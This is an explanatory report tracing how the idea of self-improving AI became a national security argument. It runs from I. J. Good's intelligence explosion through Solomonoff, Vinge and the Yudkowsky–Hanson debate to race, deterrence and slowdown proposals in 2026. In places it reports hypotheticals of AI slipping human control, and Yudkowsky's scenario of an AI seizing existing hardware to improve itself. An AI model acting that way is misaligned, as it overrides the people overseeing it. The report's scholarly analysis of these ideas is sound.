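# How the idea of self-improving AI became a national security argument, from I. J. Good to the present

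## The argument in five steps

According to the recursion argument, AI that can do AI research would accelerate its own progress so much that the first state or company to have it would gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The argument grew out of a 1965 remark by the British statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, which could do the same again. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". His remark was about machine design and did not mention rival governments. By the 2020s, policy writers, company executives and scholars of international relations were citing the same process as a reason for the United States and China to race each other, to threaten each other's data centres, or to negotiate limits. It is puzzling that a conjecture about machines is so influential in arguments about states, and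 more puzzling that people use it to support such incompatible advice.

Nearly every version of the argument relies on a few terms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it hard if it takes days to months and soft if it takes years or decades.

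None of these terms is precisely defined. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon complains that the usual account of superintelligence is "more of a placeholder than a definition". Karl Mueller, another contributor, includes the capacity for self-improvement in his definition of AGI, so a reader who accepts that AGI in his sense is coming has already accepted part of the recursion argument.

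Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. The resulting feedback speeds up AI progress sharply.
3. The gains stay with whoever is in the lead.
4. A lead in technology becomes military dominance.
5. Rivals who foresee this act beforehand.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rewrote Good's reasoning as premises and a conclusion, so that a sceptic would have to pick a premise and deny it. He concluded only that there will be superintelligence, which covers steps 1 and 2. The later claims about leaders, armies and rivals need their own support. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33 percent chance.

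The texts that built the argument differ in which steps they defend and which they borrow from others. This report uses the five steps to compare them, from Good's papers to the diplomacy of 2026.

### Where each step can break

The evidence for step 1 is already considerable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. AI's share of approved code there rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The gap between the two figures gives some idea of how much of research is work other than writing code.

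Step 1 would fail if people still had to do some of the work. GPT-6, an OpenAI model released in 2026, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced humans can complete in hours or days. If AI never managed tasks of that kind, human researchers would limit the pace of progress however quickly AI did the rest. This objection is weak, since Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. But even if Step 1 failed permanently, the later steps would still hold, because a country that got far ahead simply by buying more chips would raise the same questions about military power and frightened neighbours.

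Step 2 concerns the outcome of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build their successors and each improvement aids the next. The outcome need not be an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for explosive cases, cases where progress merely speeds up by some multiple, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

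Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who find more improvements. But the easy improvements are found first, so each further one takes more work. The returns to research, or r, measures the balance between these two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

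- If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles efficiency, and with it the workforce. The next doubling of effort takes twice the work, but twice as many workers do it, so it takes exactly as long as the last.
- If r is 2, the workforce quadruples and the next doubling takes half the time.
- If r is one half, the workforce grows by only about 41 percent. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, and progress slows.

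Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Those values would produce explosive progress if they lasted and nothing else got in the way. But the data behind them are limited, and the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stall the process. Researchers in the field are divided on the idea, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

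Chalmers gives a simple example of how step 2 could fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence produces only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, which produces a 2.5 percent gain in the one after, and so on. AI would keep doing AI research and improving itself forever, but its intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above where it began, so it would never become superintelligent.

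Faster progress also makes a head start matter more, which is how step 2 leads to step 3. Ord notes that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. In a hypothetical example, a rival six months behind would have about 70 percent of the leader's capability if capability doubled every year, but less than 2 percent if it doubled every month. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the strongest version of this view, in which any gap can only grow once AI does the research, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

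That requires the gains to be local, meaning that they stay inside one project rather than spread through the wider economy. A single theft could prevent this, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if a laggard can still steal weights deep into an intelligence explosion, a large lead may never open up. Gains can also spread without theft. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. Neither point is conclusive. Four months could be a very long time during an explosion, and Delaney adds that a country with too few chips might fall behind even with the same models.

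Step 4 moves the argument from computer science to the balance of power, which is the distribution of strength among states, and in particular whether any one of them is strong enough to overpower the others. Many writers express the fear of losing this balance with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Chalmers saw the logical gap here, though he was not writing about strategy. Programming ability can explode on its own because it amplifies itself, but the ability to make weapons can explode only to the extent that it rises with programming ability, and whether it does is a separate question.

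North Korea shows how a technological lead can fail to become dominance. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, and before 1945 a determined great power could have overrun such a state unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make it, in Fearon's judgement, quite secure against invasion. To undo that protection for nuclear states in general, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys every weapon or a near-perfect defence. Fearon doubts both, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and they liken human speculation on the subject to gorillas pondering how people might defeat them. Fearon has the stronger argument about known methods, but he accepts that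 none of his assurances would hold if AGI enabled targeted mind control.

Even the weaker claim, that great superiority brings control over a country without nuclear weapons, has often proved wrong. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not get the political outcomes it fought for.

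Step 5 introduces preventive action, which is sabotage, coercion or attack meant to stop a rival before it gains a feared capability. Mueller distinguishes it from preemption, in which a state strikes because it expects the enemy to strike first. A preventive attacker thinks fighting now is better than fighting later. Governments rely on deterrence against such attacks, which means discouraging an act by making it look unlikely to succeed or likely to do more harm than good to whoever does it.

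Step 5 depends on what leaders believe. Mueller stresses in the Kreps and Brundage collection that the true rate of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what leaders think it is. So step 5 can happen even if step 4 is false, since a government might bomb a data centre to prevent a dominance that was never possible. Steps 1 to 4 could also all be true while rivals do nothing, because their leaders dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or are content to come second. In Mueller's example, China lets the Americans win the race and plans to copy the results and put them to better use, so an attack would only interrupt its supply of results to copy.

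Steps 2 and 5 are also hard to reconcile. Delaney observes that a very fast takeoff might be over before a rival noticed, while a slow one might never produce an advantage worth fighting over. The full argument needs a takeoff of intermediate length, perhaps months to years.

### Race, stop or slow down

A government that accepts all five steps still has to decide how to act beforehand. It may try to be first, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, urged the United States to do in essays published in 2024. Or it may try to stop whoever is first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes states deterring one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, a condition it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Or it may seek an agreement under which everyone slows down. Rendall and colleagues favour such cooperation,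 and according to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development.

The same five steps can support all three recommendations because each rests on further assumptions, which its advocates do not always state. Mateusz identifies several in the case for racing: that American dominance would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough to make racing worthwhile, and that racing would still be its best option after rivals reacted. Stopping the leader requires a threatening state that can track the leader's progress, reach its targets, and make credible threats. An agreement to slow down requires a way to check compliance and governments willing to give up a chance of winning to remove the risk of losing.

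The assumption about rivals' reactions is the hardest for advocates of racing to defend. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues from their own premises that if superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, and governments understand this, then a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it is complete. That motive grows stronger as the promise of victory becomes more convincing. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over ostensibly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival, although they think the danger would grow if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

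Stopping the leader and agreeing to slow down are more like each other than either is like racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that a race speeds up both sides while mutual deterrence slows both down. A threat can therefore slow development about as much as a treaty, but with a greater risk of war if one side misjudges the other.

The argument also depends on an assumption that appears nowhere in steps 1 to 5 and may matter most. A government will want to be first only if it believes it will control what it builds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* identifies this belief as central to the case for racing. Rendall and colleagues reject it. They think a race makes humans more likely to lose control of superintelligence altogether, in which case the state that finished first would be no safer than the one that finished second.

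## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and its first heirs, 1959–1998

Doubts about control are as old as the argument for recursive self-improvement. Good raised one in the sentence that made the intelligence explosion famous, though people often quote only the first half. The sentence comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper that is mostly about how brains store memories and meanings and covers the reasoning about the explosion in a single paragraph.

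Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

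Good's condition is odd because it assumes people will have to ask the machine how to control it, and the answer is worth little unless the machine is already on their side. Chalmers quoted the passage in 2010 but stopped just before the condition. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat notes that writers almost always leave it out, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*.

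### What the definition proves

A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity is, by definition, better than anyone at designing machines. It does not immediately follow that it can design a machine better than itself, so Chalmers adds a step. If people built the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to the next.

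This fixes the logic but leaves a gap in the definition. Good compares the machine with any one man, however clever, but designing computers takes large organisations. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be a worse designer than the industry that built it. Good also doesn't say in the paragraph how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, so his argument gives a sequence of better machines but not necessarily an explosion.

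Good also needed a reason to think anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money. But if someone could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent.

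Good gave no reason for the factor of two, and one of his asides counts against it. He cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If they are not, extra hardware is not enough without the right organisation. Speed gave him better grounds for optimism, since he expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does.

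Good's estimate of the machine's value was half a joke. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good valued the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, to build it, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify the expense. But he admitted that the machine's value might be negative, because the human race might become redundant. A loss of that size would be an equally good reason to stop the work.

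Chalmers separates these claims by distinguishing three levels of machine. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then needs three premises:

- Equivalence: there will be AI.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
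- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Good's reply to Bowden is his case for extension, and his famous paragraph is his case for amplification. Chalmers calls the step from AI+ to AI++ the key claim of the intelligence explosion. The argument does depend mostly on this step, since someone could accept the other two premises and expect machines more intelligent than people but no explosion. The step also assumes that we can measure intelligence and compare it across systems, because otherwise "more intelligent" has no clear meaning.

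Chalmers's argument for equivalence does not depend on progress in programming. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He allows centuries for this step and decades for each of the other two. A timescale of decades suits a philosopher asking whether superintelligence will ever exist, but it is much too loose for a strategist, because a rival could catch up a great deal in twenty years.

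Chalmers adds that each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A government that bombed a rival's data centre would count, and so would two governments that agreed not to build one. The conclusion that superintelligence will arrive therefore assumes that the behaviour predicted in step 5 of the recursion argument does not occur.

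### Good's earlier versions and the Cold War

Good had been working towards the 1965 paragraph for years. He cites three of his own earlier pieces beside it, the oldest a book review from 1951. The next is *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a report based on a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. The company had hired him for a few weeks, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good was not very impressed, and his list of Rosenblatt's contributions begins with his having "selected a good name".

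Good describes the explosion on the last page of his 1959 paper. Once someone has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, he expects it to be able to design a better one. Machines will then take over all the problems of science and technology, and people will no longer need to work. He writes that the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good thus made control the designers' job in 1959, but by 1965 he was relying on the machine to explain how to control it.

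In the 1959 report, Good also made an argument about speed that is missing from the later paragraph. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and that there would then be only a very short period between having no very good machines and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this period and give people time to adapt. His premise turned out to be wrong. Neural networks proved useful for recognising speech and handwriting, and for approving credit, long before anyone could call them ultraintelligent. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with step 3, because a single owner would not obviously stay ahead in a world with a great many excellent machines.

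Good discussed politics in a 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which Barrat quotes. He expected intelligent machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, and thought they would have to, to make up for the trouble they caused. He predicted that curing disease would lead to overpopulation and that efficient low-grade robots would put people out of work. These are matters of labour and health policy, not the balance of power.

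The omission is striking given where Good worked. During the Second World War he worked as a statistician at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, where he helped develop ways to use Colossus, an early electronic computer. In David Banks's interview *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), he recalls discussing machine intelligence and automatic chess there with Alan Turing. From 1948 to 1959 he worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. According to MacTutor, an online archive of mathematicians' biographies, he said in the early 1950s that as a pure mathematician he might have discovered something important enough for bad people to misuse, whereas his work at GCHQ was pointless but harmless. He then moved to a naval research laboratory, and the title page of the 1959 report lists his affiliation as the Royal Naval Scientific Service.

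The 1965 paper itself has a defence connection. Good thanks Mrs Euthie Anthony "of IDA" for typing it. His CV (2004) lists him as a consultant to the Communications Research Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses from 1962 to 1964. He finished the first draft in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964, so "IDA" is almost certainly that institute, which the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* places in Princeton, New Jersey. His obituary in the Los Angeles Times (2009) says that he worked for British intelligence and the US Defense Department after the war. The CV mentions the consultancy in one line and does not describe the work, so there is no basis for thinking the institute commissioned the paper or wanted an ultraintelligent machine.

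The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good does not say what threatens mankind, beyond a later mention of the problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat thinks Good had in mind the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, and points to the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy. The dates support only part of this. Kennedy died seven months after Good completed his first draft. The missile crisis may have inspired the opening line, since Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper in the same month, October 1962, but it cannot have inspired the idea of an intelligence explosion, which was in print by June 1959.

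Of the five steps, Good gets the first from his definition and argues for the second, but the other three are missing. He writes about the survival of "man". When he did connect computers with relations between states, he was hopeful. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) mentions a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised international cooperation, and suggests founding an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines.

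Good's predicted dates were too early. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000. He was more accurate about the machine itself, which he expected to be a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by reward and punishment and very good with language.

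### Putting numbers on the explosion

Good had given no rate for the process he described, but the American researcher Ray Solomonoff supplied one in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff treated a machine with human-level ability in science as one milestone, and a set of machines equal to the entire community of computer scientists, which he put at 10,000 people, as the decisive one.

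At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the cost would therefore halve every two years. Cheaper computing would make it possible to run more artificial scientists, who would lower the cost further.

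He put this into two equations:

- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, with 1 as its starting value, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on new machines. The constant A is about 0.173, which makes the cost halve every four years if the community does not grow. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because growth depends on c², the community becomes infinite after a finite time, whatever the level of spending. If growth were proportional to c, the community would grow exponentially but always remain finite. At R = 1, enough to buy a second community in one year at the starting price, the community becomes infinite in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, so cutting the budget by 99 percent makes the wait less than five times as long.

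To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion that year, but $100 million by 2025 if the price halved every four years. If someone then spent $10 million a year, the "infinity point" would come about 11 years later, around 2036.

Solomonoff did not believe the prediction of infinite growth. In science, he wrote, such results usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and he settled for growth by a factor of at least 100 over those 11 years. He considered the most doubtful assumption to be that computing would keep getting cheaper. Valves, transistors and integrated circuits had each arrived in time to keep costs falling, but expecting undiscovered technologies to do the same was "only a faith". Another weakness is that the equations assume the same amount of research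 will always halve the cost of computing again, however many times it has already halved. Later models of research returns drop this assumption, and without it the explosion may not occur.

The evidence on self-improving programs was not encouraging either. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko did well in several fields but could not produce good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff reported both failures and listed useful self-improvement among his future milestones.

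Chalmers later named the two processes in Solomonoff's essay. In a speed explosion, machines design faster processors, run on them, and design the next ones sooner. In a population explosion, the number of artificial researchers rises rapidly. Neither requires any machine to be smarter than a human. Solomonoff's equations combine the two, because c measures total capacity, which can rise through more machines or faster ones.

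Solomonoff came close to step 4 when he considered what a scientific community 100 times larger would do. It might produce in one year what the previous century had produced, and his list of that century's achievements included relativity, aeroplanes, lasers and fusion bombs. A state that made such advances a year before its rivals would plainly be formidable, but Solomonoff imagined mankind receiving them together, and worried about whether people could understand them in time. He also wrote that the military use of nuclear energy had brought neither military goals "nor security of any sort".

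The novelist Vernor Vinge gave the event its popular name, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he traced the word to a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had meant only that ordinary technical progress was accelerating. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

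Three years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to become one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, reduced the speed explosion to a few lines. Chalmers quotes them. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and suppose the researchers are themselves computer programs. The first doubling takes two years. The programs now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year by the calendar. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

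2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. After ten doublings, the programs run 1,024 times as fast as they did at the start, and the four-year mark is about a day and a half away.

Physical limits rule out the infinity, as Chalmers points out, because no computer can be infinitely fast in a universe with finite energy. They affect the timetable less. If the limit were a thousand times the starting speed, the programs would still reach it just before the end of the fourth year. Any part of the work that does not speed up with the programs would disrupt the timetable more. Suppose a new generation of chips always takes at least six months to manufacture. The first doubling then takes two years, the second takes one year, and every later one takes six months, so after four years the programs are 16 times as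 fast as at the start. Their speed keeps doubling four times as often as it did at the beginning, but this is ordinary exponential growth.

Others challenged the series at once on the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists. The economist Robin Hanson had argued there that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996) that "recursive Moore's Law", his name for the accelerating series, would outpace any task's rise in difficulty, however steep. In the same thread, Hanson (1996) answered that computer power is not the same as smartness, and Eugene Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was still doubling steadily.

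Hanson had the stronger argument. Infinite speed would overcome any finite difficulty, but that reply fails if there is a physical limit on speed. If programs can become at most a million times faster, and each step in intelligence takes a thousand times as much work as the last, then even at top speed the fourth step takes a thousand times as long as the first did at the original speed. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and abandoned its argument from hardware trends.

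### Good's reversal

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography to go with his acceptance speech. He wrote one in the third person, but no one read it aloud at the ceremony. It became known because his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat after Good's death in 2009.

In it, Good recalls his opening line about the survival of man. He wrote it "during the Cold War" and now suspects that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thinks that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking ...", and he compares people to lemmings.

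Rival states did finally enter Good's account, though he gave them only a sentence and did not explain how their competition would work. In his biography, competition keeps everyone from stopping, and the machines take over. No state wins, so states have a different role here from the one the recursion argument later gave them.

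## The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate on hard takeoff, 2008–2013

An intelligence explosion would give one country power over all the others only if the gains stayed with whoever started it. Good and his early followers gave no reason to expect that. Yudkowsky and Hanson, who had already argued about accelerating computers in 1996, took up the question in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. According to Dai and Crowley's online guide of the same title, they also debated these themes in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.

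Yudkowsky predicted that at some point an AI would "go FOOM", meaning that within weeks or even hours it would become far smarter than anything else around, and would soon produce technology that would take people decades. Most critics, he noted, objected that this was too fast, but Hanson objected that it was too local. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together, so the two men disagreed mainly about step 3.

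### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky's project starts with a seed AI, a program built to rewrite itself. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) writes that computer scientists have dreamed of such software since the field began. Yudkowsky tried to explain why a program improving itself would differ from ordinary progress, in which inventions also help people make more inventions.

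Yudkowsky distinguished between a product and whatever improves it. Evolution improved cats for millions of years, with almost no effect on how well evolution itself worked. Human inventors work much faster, and writing and science have made them more effective, but their brains are much the same as those of the first farmers. He argued that all the acceleration in history had therefore come from evolution and human brains, which had themselves hardly changed.

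A seed AI would remove that limit. A request for a better chess program would produce only that, but if someone asked for a better way to store and retrieve memories, the AI could install the result in itself and use its improved memory in every later task, including its next redesign.

Yudkowsky compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. An owner who buys more bonds with it earns compound interest. In symbols, y = mt gives way to

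dy/dt = my

and the solution is exponential. He didn't think anyone could forecast an AI with such an equation, only that feedback changes the type of curve. Human progress is already roughly exponential with unchanging brains. He therefore expected an AI that redesigned itself either to leave exponential growth behind or to run out of improvements almost at once. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, does the latter. If it processes its own code, it might gain 50 percent once and then nothing. A steady climb would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

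With r at one half, a self-improving AI would keep improving but at a slowing rate, so exploding and stopping are not the only possible outcomes. Hanson raised a different objection, using the analogy of a start-up. The start-up could study many models of demand for its product and find that in nearly all of them it either loses its money or earns billions. Investors should still be wary, because very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions. Yudkowsky answered by pointing to Microsoft and Google. Their success shows that explosive growth is possible, but not that any given project is likely to achieve it.

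### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's other illustration was a nuclear pile. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in this way. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes how Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago raised k to only 1.0006 on 2 December 1942. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, so it had grown about 16,000-fold by the time they shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

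The reaction was slow enough to control only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

AI also has fast and slow returns. A new chip factory takes years to build, but an AI might rewrite its code or rent more computers in hours. Yudkowsky pointed out that an investment that grows by a tenth of a percent an hour is far better than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. The first would grow more than 6,000-fold in that year. He therefore expected an AI to improve its software and take over existing hardware long before it relied on new chips. Extra hardware could push k above 1, as extra uranium does, because every improvement to the code would then run on more machines.

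Yudkowsky did not think the process had to begin with Good's ultraintelligent machine, since evolution had produced people without being able to write a paper on computer science. He guessed that the threshold lay somewhere in the wide range between a better optimising compiler and a very fast version of John von Neumann.

### What brains suggest

Yudkowsky acknowledges that uranium is no evidence about AI. Whether k would exceed 1 depends on what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to get faster or more hardware or to improve its design. If k is below 1, self-improvement peters out. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, an intelligence explosion follows. Bostrom later expressed the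 relation between effort and difficulty as a formula, and other researchers have tried to measure it as r.

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from the evolution of the brain. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He uses both facts against people who argue that each equal step in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power.

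Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's supply. If a mutation had let the brain do the same work on 19 percent, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would have favored saving the energy, and brains would have shrunk. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concludes that additional thinking must still have been worth the energy.

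One objection is that competition among early humans may have depended increasingly on intelligence. Selection for intelligence would then have strengthened in each successive period, and a steady record could hide falling returns. Yudkowsky replies with population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 100,000, the chance is about 6 percent and the spread takes about 768 generations. If later improvements had brought only tiny benefits, most of them would never have spread.

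This limits how far the benefits can have fallen, but they are benefits to reproduction. If mates strongly preferred slightly cleverer partners, a small improvement in thinking could have led to many more offspring. Yudkowsky grants that this may have happened to some degree.

A further complication is that people reached the Moon because language let millions of them pool what they knew, and a species can gain that advantage only once. Yudkowsky answers that people may have barely begun to exploit that advantage, since they cannot copy a skill from one brain to another, as AIs perhaps could.

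When Yudkowsky used the comparison with chimpanzees in 2008, Hanson rightly called it "far from sufficient" to rule out diminishing returns. The fossils are evidence against a severe slowdown on the way to human intelligence, but they only show what evolution could do, and engineers may face different limits. They also stop at the human level, where the intelligence explosion is supposed to start.

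### Thousands of small insights

Hanson wanted a precedent for a hard takeoff. He imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making tools, and keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work.

The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Engelbart had the right idea decades early and a skilled team to carry it out, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

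Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference. He argued that good tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In 2010 he made the same point about New York, which works because of countless details that nobody fully understands. He thought minds were as intricate as cities, and no one fears that a genius with a theory of cities will suddenly build a city that enslaves all the others.

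Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart failed because the feedback was too weak. The tools helped the engineers but did not change their brains. A seed AI could improve its own intelligence, which is a real difference, but it would still have to find the thousands of small improvements faster than everyone else combined.

In 2013, Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to AI research. Seven billion human brains perform something like 10²⁶ operations a second, but he argued that hardly any of that goes into AI research. Most people are not scientists, and scientists spend years learning what others already know and then exchange ideas through slow speech. His estimate is only a guess, but the case for a local intelligence explosion needs something like it to be true.

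The two also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson was sympathetic to Douglas Lenat, who had concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. If lack of knowledge is what limits AIs, a clever design gives its owner less of an advantage, and rivals can import the knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed testing an AI by replacing all its English words with meaningless labels and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, but he thought Cyc would have almost nothing left. Hanson replied that the same test would leave a person unable to hold a conversation.

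### Hanson's model of the economy

Hanson had worked out in 1998 what machine intelligence might do to economic growth. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, begins with a standard equation for output:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. He then lets labour include both people and machines that can replace them. While such machines are too expensive to build, computers make human workers more productive and wages rise. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors build them in great numbers and wages fall as fast as computer prices do. People can still get richer, provided they own a constant share of the capital.

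With cautious values for the exponents and computer prices that halve every two years, the modeled economy grows by 4.3 percent a year without these machines and by 45 percent with them. The doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months, largely because the supply of workers no longer depends on human births.

In this version, technology improves at a fixed rate. Hanson also tried one in which it improves with experience of production, where shifting just 4 percent of human labour's share to machines is enough to make growth accelerate continually. Hanson's equations can therefore produce something like an explosion. But they describe a single competitive economy with no separate firms or countries, so they cannot show one firm or country pulling ahead of the others. Because the model assumes that the gains spread, it is not evidence that they would.

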